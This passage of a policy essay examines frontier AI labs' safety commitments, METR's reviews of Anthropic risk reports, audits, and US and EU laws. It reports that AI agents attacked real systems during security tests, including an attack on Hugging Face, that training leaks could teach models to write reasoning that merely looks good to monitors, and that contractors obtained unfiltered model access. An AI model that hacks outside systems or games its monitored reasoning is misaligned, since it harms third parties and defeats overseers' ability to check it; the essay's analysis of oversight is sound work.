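Something similar may have happened when Anthropic revised its novel weapons threshold in May 2026. The Next Web points out that in the August Risk Report, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help the relevant attackers, which was the old test, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. The models may not have met the old threshold either, because it applied only to more destructive weapons, but after the revision Anthropic no longer had to decide whether they did.

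Mowshowitz defends a company's right to relax its rules, because companies that could never relax them would never write strict ones. But he wants much stronger reasons for a change, especially if a rule is about to apply, and thinks labs should sometimes keep to a rule even after they have come to think it foolish. He no longer takes the labs' policies literally. He expects labs to get around a threshold if a harmless model crosses it, and to act with caution if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, the policies are a fair guide to the labs' intentions, but they don't work as if-then commitments, which are meant to settle the response before anyone is under pressure.

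### The unfiltered contractor chats

Anthropic's failure with contractor chats was different because the company kept its rule but did not apply it. For eleven months, its biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

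The cause was a flag intended for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the exchanges never reached any of Anthropic's review systems. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that ASL-3 is designed to stop. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses).

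This was arguably a breach of the policy. Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections into force and allowed exemptions from the filters only for trusted users. Tens of thousands of people it had not vetted itself hardly count as trusted. But nobody seems to have decided to break the rule, which suggests that a company can fail to keep a commitment for eleven months while sincerely believing that it is keeping it.

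#### Looking for misuse afterwards

After it discovered the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the users had written during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

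The evidence for this is good but incomplete. It is weakest for the red-teaming transcripts. Anthropic says an attacker could have gone through a red-teaming job. An attacker's questions there would look much like everyone else's. Staff read 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts in this group. If about 34 of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had a 5 per cent chance of missing them all. Anthropic could have read the other 348 in a few days.

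#### How breaches come to light

No outsider could have detected this breach from public evidence. An auditor could have found every safeguard described in Anthropic's February Risk Report working and still missed the breach, because the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk to "low", and now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

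Anthropic discovered some of its other failures only with outside help. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and were using its models for other purposes. The Next Web reports that the flaw remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

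Anthropic was also slow to notice that its models had attacked real systems during security tests. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, notes in a follow-up letter to the company that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office adds that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

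One lab's admission led another to look, which is an argument for disclosure even though the sequence is embarrassing for Anthropic. Anthropic says it published its own failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. However, OpenAI did reveal a lot about its agents' attack on Hugging Face and gave outside researchers access to information about it. Newton (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI was not required to publish this much detail.

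#### Candour and the public record

Differences in what labs disclose make it harder to compare them fairly. Suppose two labs each break ten promises in a year. The first detects eight of the breaches and publishes them all, while the second detects four and publishes one. A ranking based on known breaches would place the first lab lower, although it has better detection and is more honest. The AI Safety Index partly avoids this problem by giving credit for sharing information, and Anthropic's B+ is the highest grade in that category.

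Anthropic can comply with some of its commitments, such as the one on safeguards described in its Risk Reports, by disclosing that it deviated from them. In August the company disclosed that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence the rewards they received in training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Mowshowitz quotes its estimate that this affected 5.1 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic had repeatedly believed it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more. The company kept its promise by reporting the problem, but doing so did not undo the damage to a method it relies on to monitor its models.

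Mowshowitz became more favourable to Anthropic after reading the August report, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. His view depends on the report not having left out anything worse. Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft section on misalignment with internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model called the section candid and largely faithful, but objected that the company had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. It said Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report with the incident still redacted.

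## Review and audit by outside parties

Readers of a redacted Risk Report have to trust the company about what it removed. Outside experts who see the full text can tell readers whether that trust is justified, and experts with more access can check the facts behind the text. The value of these reviews depends on what the experts can see, how independent they are, what standard they apply, and what happens to a company that doesn't meet it.

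### Four kinds of outside check

A model evaluation measures what one model can do or how it behaves. An external review assesses the argument in a lab's risk report. A procedural compliance review checks whether a lab followed its own procedures. An audit compares a lab's claims and practices with a standard that someone else set.

| Check | Access | Independence | Standard | Consequence of failing |
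|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Often a short period with the model, plus data from the lab | Varies; the lab may edit the published summary | Often none, because the result is a measurement | None, unless the lab's policy attaches one |
| External review | The full or nearly full risk report | The lab chooses the reviewers, under conflict rules | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Public criticism |
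| Procedural compliance review | Records of what the lab did | The lab commissions a third party | The lab's own policy | None specified in Anthropic's policy |
| Audit | Enough internal evidence to verify the lab's claims | The auditor must be free of conflicts | Published criteria from outside the lab | An adverse opinion, which matters if someone requires a pass |

METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical model evaluation. METR (2026) had access to the model, including its visible reasoning, for ten working days and ran a few of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, such as scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

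### How external review works under Anthropic's policy

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls external review an experiment, because no established organisations or procedures exist for it. A full review has six steps:

1. Anthropic must arrange a review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version is significantly redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can judge that the redactions are significant. The Trust can also request a review of any report, or part of one, and this review may be private.
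2. Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve them. They need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, and they should have reasons to be candid.
3. Anthropic checks for conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation, the reviewers and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and superiors also may not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone who works there.
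4. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It may redact only what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can divide the sections among several reviewers, provided that at least one sees each section.
5. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers assess the information, the reasoning and the public redactions, explain any disagreements, and recommend ways to reduce the risk.
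6. The reviewers publish a written report. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticise the Risk Report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

None of these steps lets a reviewer stop a release. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They normally decide before the board and the Trust receive the report, so the reviewers' comments could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

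A more serious weakness is that the trigger depends on Anthropic's own assessment. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research. If the company underestimates a model, it also avoids the compulsory review that might have corrected the mistake. The Trust can still request a review, but it has to suspect a problem first.

### METR's review of the February report

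METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025 and its fifth in November 2026, according to METR's list. The trigger just described did not require any of these reviews, because Anthropic had not concluded that any of the models was highly capable.

METR's review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research most clearly shows what an outsider can find. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Most of its automated tests were no longer useful because models scored too highly on them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress.

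The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The answer that implied the least risk was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1 per cent, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the chance was very low.

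Five of the 16 participants initially chose other answers. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of them had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on those people, but some of the other eleven might also have misread the question, and Anthropic did not ask them to reconsider.

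METR's other main objection was to the argument itself, because ruling out full automation did not rule out the dangers that Anthropic was worried about. AI could do all the engineering, run every experiment and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of research. This would not be full automation, but it might speed up AI progress enough to cause those dangers.

Even so, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low. It based this conclusion largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. Some of this evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not have justified the release beforehand. The review, published on 8 May, also did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

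METR published two versions of its review. One assessed the report as Anthropic had released it, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not do so, and made no redactions.

### The August report and what the public version left out

METR reviewed two sections of the August report. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section using only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but did not alter any conclusions. The review appeared on 20 October, more than two months after the report.

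METR had much more evidence for its review of the section on automated research, because it was also investigating the pace of Anthropic's research. It had extensive internal data as well as the private version of the report when it judged that the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold.

The public version of the report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

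The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. Anthropic has asked governments to require public reports that would let a reader reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. The August report may have met that test for the overall risk, which METR also considered low. It did much worse on the threshold, where a small difference determines whether Anthropic has new duties. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this without the private version.

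### The November assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, the same day as that review, but involved far more than checking a report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

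The METR team saw data on each main stage of training, the computing power used for different kinds of work, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's forecasts and estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR's estimates depend on which models it includes and how it analyses them.

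| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the AECI | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Values that METR says would not surprise it | About 1.3 to 3 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's recent progress. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

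METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the increase, and the pace without it would be about 1.2. METR is very unsure of the 80 per cent figure and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. But Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

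These figures don't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which requires a doubling. The main estimate is slightly below 2, but the confidence interval extends well above it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and finds the estimate unsurprising. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

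#### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could show rivals how to do the same.

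METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Another expert might have interpreted the same data differently. Readers can check METR's calculations from the index, but they have to trust its judgement on the rest.

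The redactions covered one of the most important subjects. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them in exchange for the investigation. He also suggests that Congress demand the full report, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

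### Whether review changes what a lab does

METR's work has had some effect on how Anthropic describes its evidence. The company planned to correct the miscounted survey answer after METR pointed it out. An effect on the company's rules is harder to show. METR sent its list of disagreements about the February report on 25 March. Eight days later Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold for automated research, and it revised the definition again in July. METR had argued that faster research could be dangerous even without full automation, and by August Anthropic was paying close attention to the pace of its research. But Anthropic attributes both revisions to further discussion of the threshold, without mentioning METR.

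Anthropic made its November declaration five days after METR published its findings, but the company had already warned investors, and its own private estimates pointed to the same conclusion. METR's findings may have made it harder for Anthropic to wait, but the company could have reached the same decision without them.

There is no public sign that any of METR's reviews delayed a release. This is weak evidence against outside review, because in both of its reviews of automated research METR agreed that the risk was low, and it did not call for a delay. A harder test would be a review that found a risk unacceptable when a rival was about to release a similar model. The chief executive would then have to choose between the reviewer's advice and the company's commercial interests, and the policy would not prevent a release.

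Outsiders may have more influence when they look for specific faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. A working attack on a lab's monitoring is harder to dispute than a judgement about catastrophic risk, and fixing the weakness is in the lab's interest.

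### How independent METR is

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), says that the team has six researchers, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up its right to veto publication, but it can still demand redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

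The redaction terms for the November assessment seem to have been broader, since they covered any non-public information. METR had started that assessment in August, two months before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so METR's next assessment should be a better test of how narrow the categories are in practice.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a meaningful check because it lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic. Anthropic's looser conflict rules exclude partners and housemates but not close friends, and they don't forbid a shared workplace.

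METR is in a better financial position. It takes no payment from Anthropic for these assessments, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million from funders over six months. It also works with several labs, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents escaping human control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But all of this work requires the labs' permission, and METR would have much less to study if they withdrew it. Anthropic's policy warns against reviewers whose success depends entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. That description fits METR less well now that it has new funding, but METR still needs access from the labs.

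METR has disagreed with Anthropic about both the February survey and the threshold, which is good evidence of candour, though neither disagreement forced Anthropic to do anything burdensome. Gyges's point about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors.

Deeper access also makes the evaluator a target for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-like access to several leading labs would know secrets from all of them, so a lab that demands strong security from its reviewers may be protecting those secrets rather than trying to keep reviewers out.

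### Assessors under the White House accord

The September accord commits six companies to hire an outside auditor or evaluator but does not define who qualifies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, a company could restrict the assessment to a few safe subjects or hire the firm that helped design its controls, and the published result might look like an endorsement of the whole company.

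Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit their own work to independent checks. One such check is accreditation, in which an outside body examines whether an assessor is competent and impartial, and can withdraw its approval if the assessor's work is poor. No accrediting body approves assessors under the accord.

Desai has a commercial interest in stricter requirements. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and such requirements would bring it business and could exclude competitors. But anyone can confirm the gap she describes by reading the accord. She also accepts that assurance firms are not qualified to assess everything. They have experience with internal controls and evidence, but assessing a frontier lab also requires technical evaluators who understand how models behave.

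Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt Claude, the kind of relationship Desai wants assessors to disclose. This relationship doesn't prove that an assessment by Accenture would be biased, but the accord has no rule that outsiders could use to judge.

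Existing certificates only partly fill the gap. Desai mentions a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's security and other controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This could help a business decide whether to buy an agent, but the public could not use it to judge whether a lab had made a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, because that would require an agreed standard for such arguments.

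### What a full audit would require

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, has tried to describe what audits of frontier labs should involve, though it does not plan to audit labs itself. Miles Brundage, who previously led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper by Brundage and colleagues, defines the practice as rigorous third-party verification of a lab's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information.

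The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a lab's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the lab tries to deceive them. A company that announced an audit would have to say which level it had reached, so customers could tell a brief inspection from a thorough one.

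METR's November assessment would probably fall well short of the highest level. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw a great deal, but they worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied. Although there is no sign that Anthropic falsified anything, a method that depends on a lab's honesty could not support an agreement between rivals who distrust each other. Supporting such an agreement is one of the main reasons to want audits. Rivals would also want every lab held to the same standard, which a common body would have to set.

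### A standards body for frontier labs

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit, funded by its members, that regulates brokerage firms in the United States. It writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

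An industry body could solve several problems with current reviews. It could apply the same tests to every lab, employ more specialists than a small non-profit can, and assign each company its assessor. It could also change its tests faster than Congress can change a law.

But FINRA is an imperfect model because it oversees thousands of firms, few of them important enough to dominate it. A body for frontier AI might have half a dozen main members, which would provide much of its money and expertise. Expelling one of them would also disrupt far more customers than expelling an ordinary broker, so the threat of expulsion might not be credible. A government agency with the power to overrule the body would reduce both problems.

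Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a common body for outside audits in mid-September, but the White House accord they signed two weeks later did not create one and lets each company choose its own auditor. The signatories may still create one, and the assessments due under the accord could give them experience to draw on.

#### Labs that refuse

FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to join. A broker that left to avoid an inspection would lose most of its business. A voluntary AI body would have no comparable power over a lab. If the body demanded a delay, the lab could resign, and its rivals would then have a reason to resign too.

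In the two-lab game, inspection alone is not enough, because without a penalty even perfect detection leaves the incentives unchanged. The detection rate multiplied by the penalty must exceed 2, so an enforcer that catches half of all racers needs a penalty of more than 4. If embedded evaluators raised the detection rate to 80 per cent, a penalty of more than 2.5 would suffice.

Governments could give the body power most directly by making membership, or a passed assessment, a legal condition of releasing a frontier model. They could also refuse to buy from labs that don't join. If a lab rejected an assessment, US officials could use powers they already have, such as the export controls they imposed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

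Private companies could also apply pressure. Large customers might buy only from labs that had passed an audit, and insurers might refuse to cover other labs or charge them more. This could work on a lab that sells mainly to businesses. It would have less effect on models that a company uses only internally, because those have no customers. It would have almost no effect on a foreign lab that gives its weights away, and a US membership rule could not stop that lab from publishing them abroad.

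## Laws that turn commitments into duties

A lab that dislikes a decision by a voluntary standards body can resign, but it can avoid a law only by leaving the places where the law applies. Several legislatures have now passed laws on frontier AI, but some of these laws let the lab decide most of what it has to do.

### Three legal techniques

A law can require a lab to publish a safety framework and follow it, or to meet a standard set by legislators or officials, such as a particular level of security. It can also give officials the power to test a model, and to restrict or stop it.

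Suppose a lab's framework promises background checks for everyone with access to its model weights, and the lab skips them. Without a law, critics can only complain. If the lab has a legal duty to follow its framework, the state can take it to court and seek a penalty. But the lab writes the framework, and if it had promised checks only "where appropriate", skipping them might not have been a breach. Such a law even gives a lab's lawyers a reason to weaken the framework, because a court can more easily find that the lab broke a precise promise than a vague one.

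An outside standard avoids this problem, but officials have to know enough to set it well, and it may go out of date. Giving officials the power to test or stop models requires fewer rules in advance, but this only helps if they notice a danger in time and are willing to act.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was the first US state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It mostly uses the publish-and-follow technique (GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025, reproduces the text). New York's RAISE Act originally went further, but the amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced it with a law similar to California's. The European Union's AI Act uses all three techniques for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its strictest rules cover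 models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Same | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market |
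| Main duty | Publish a framework and follow it | Same, but the framework must give details | Assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the model |
| Reporting serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to believe one has occurred | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
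| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office that makes rules | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Dates | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |

#### How far SB 53 binds a lab

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set any thresholds or specify any safeguards. A developer that rarely used outside assessors could arguably comply by saying so in its framework.

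The developer can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A lab could therefore drop a safeguard immediately and explain the decision a month later. Anthropic's own policy is stricter, because the company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

The law would affect the four kinds of statement in Anthropic's policy differently. A company commitment becomes enforceable if it appears in the framework that the law requires, but Anthropic mainly uses separate documents for legal compliance. A competitor-contingent commitment would be enforceable too, but the attorney general would have to prove that the condition was met. Public goals are even harder to enforce if the company writes that they are not firm promises. The attorney general cannot enforce an industry-wide recommendation, because it doesn't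 describe what the lab itself will do.

A recommendation could still gain some legal force indirectly. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If most labs adopted one of Anthropic's recommendations, the others would have to explain their approach to it, though they could probably say they had decided against it.

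SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is broader because it covers voluntary documents as well as required ones. It might cover Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied on weapons filters without mentioning that they were not running on the contractor platforms. But the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic apparently did not know about the gap, so the attorney general would find it hard to win a case.

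Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on the wording of its own framework, as an early dispute shows. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that this model could not. The law gives outsiders no right to take such a dispute to court, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

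SB 53 is also weak on detecting violations, because it doesn't provide for inspectors or require an audit. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have mandated third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This is more than most labs' frameworks promise on internal use, but the state doesn't receive the evidence behind the company's conclusions.

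The penalties are also small for these companies. A lab with annual revenue of $12 billion takes in about $1.4 million an hour, enough to cover the maximum fine for one violation in about 45 minutes. In the two-lab game, a penalty of this size would not deter a lab that expected to gain even one extra day of sales by racing. The attorney general could allege several violations at once, however, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

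#### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard set by law rather than by the lab. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026, before any developer had to meet the standard, she signed amendments that replaced it with a duty for developers to publish their own commitments and follow them.

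New York's amended law is still somewhat stronger than California's. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. California lets a developer choose its own reasonable schedule for reporting on internal use, but in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the schedule. The office can also make rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must register with the office and pay its costs, and they may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without registering. That prohibition is much weaker than it sounds, because the fine for failing to register is only $1,000 a day.

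Illinois added a requirement for third-party audits in July 2026. Its SB 315 borrows many core duties from the other two states and takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company complies with its own standards. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York had dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

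These audits, like those under the White House accord, could catch a lab that failed to apply its own safeguards, but a lab that made only modest promises could pass every year.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The Act sets this standard itself, so a lab can't escape these duties by leaving them out of its framework. However, an engineer can't tell what to build from general words such as "adequate".

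The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company must write a safety framework, set the level of risk it will accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. The company still decides much of what it promises, but the AI Office can challenge what it receives under a law whose standard is independent of those promises.

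#### Signing and refusing

By August 2025, the signatories of the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the initial list.

Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the voluntary Code. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply, whereas other companies have to show by adequate alternative means that they meet the same duties. Non-signatories may also have to answer more questions from the AI Office, and they can't point to commitments under the Code when the Commission decides the size of a fine.

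#### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures and impose fines, as *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) explains article by article. It can also restrict a model's availability, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Companies can't lawfully decline, whereas the US scheme for reviewing models is voluntary.

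The Commission took its first formal step on 24 August, when the AI Office sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler warns in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggested.

On 11 September a journalist asked Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. He said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

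In October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the case the first test of those rules. Neither report mentions a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

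Constantin reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that its duties apply to models placed on the EU market, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. The Commission could answer that providers must manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If that argument fails, the EU's strongest powers, like many voluntary schemes, will not cover unreleased models.

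The AI Office also has to find out about incidents. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post". The Commission has since opened separate information channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on general-purpose models, and whistleblowers.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July. At the staffing METR used for its November assessment of Anthropic, 36 people could run about 14 such assessments at once, which is more than the unit's size suggests. But Anthropic was willing to be assessed, whereas a regulator also has to argue with lawyers, and its staff have other duties.

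### Federal law in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It was still in House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

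#### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill combines all three techniques. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a company's size.

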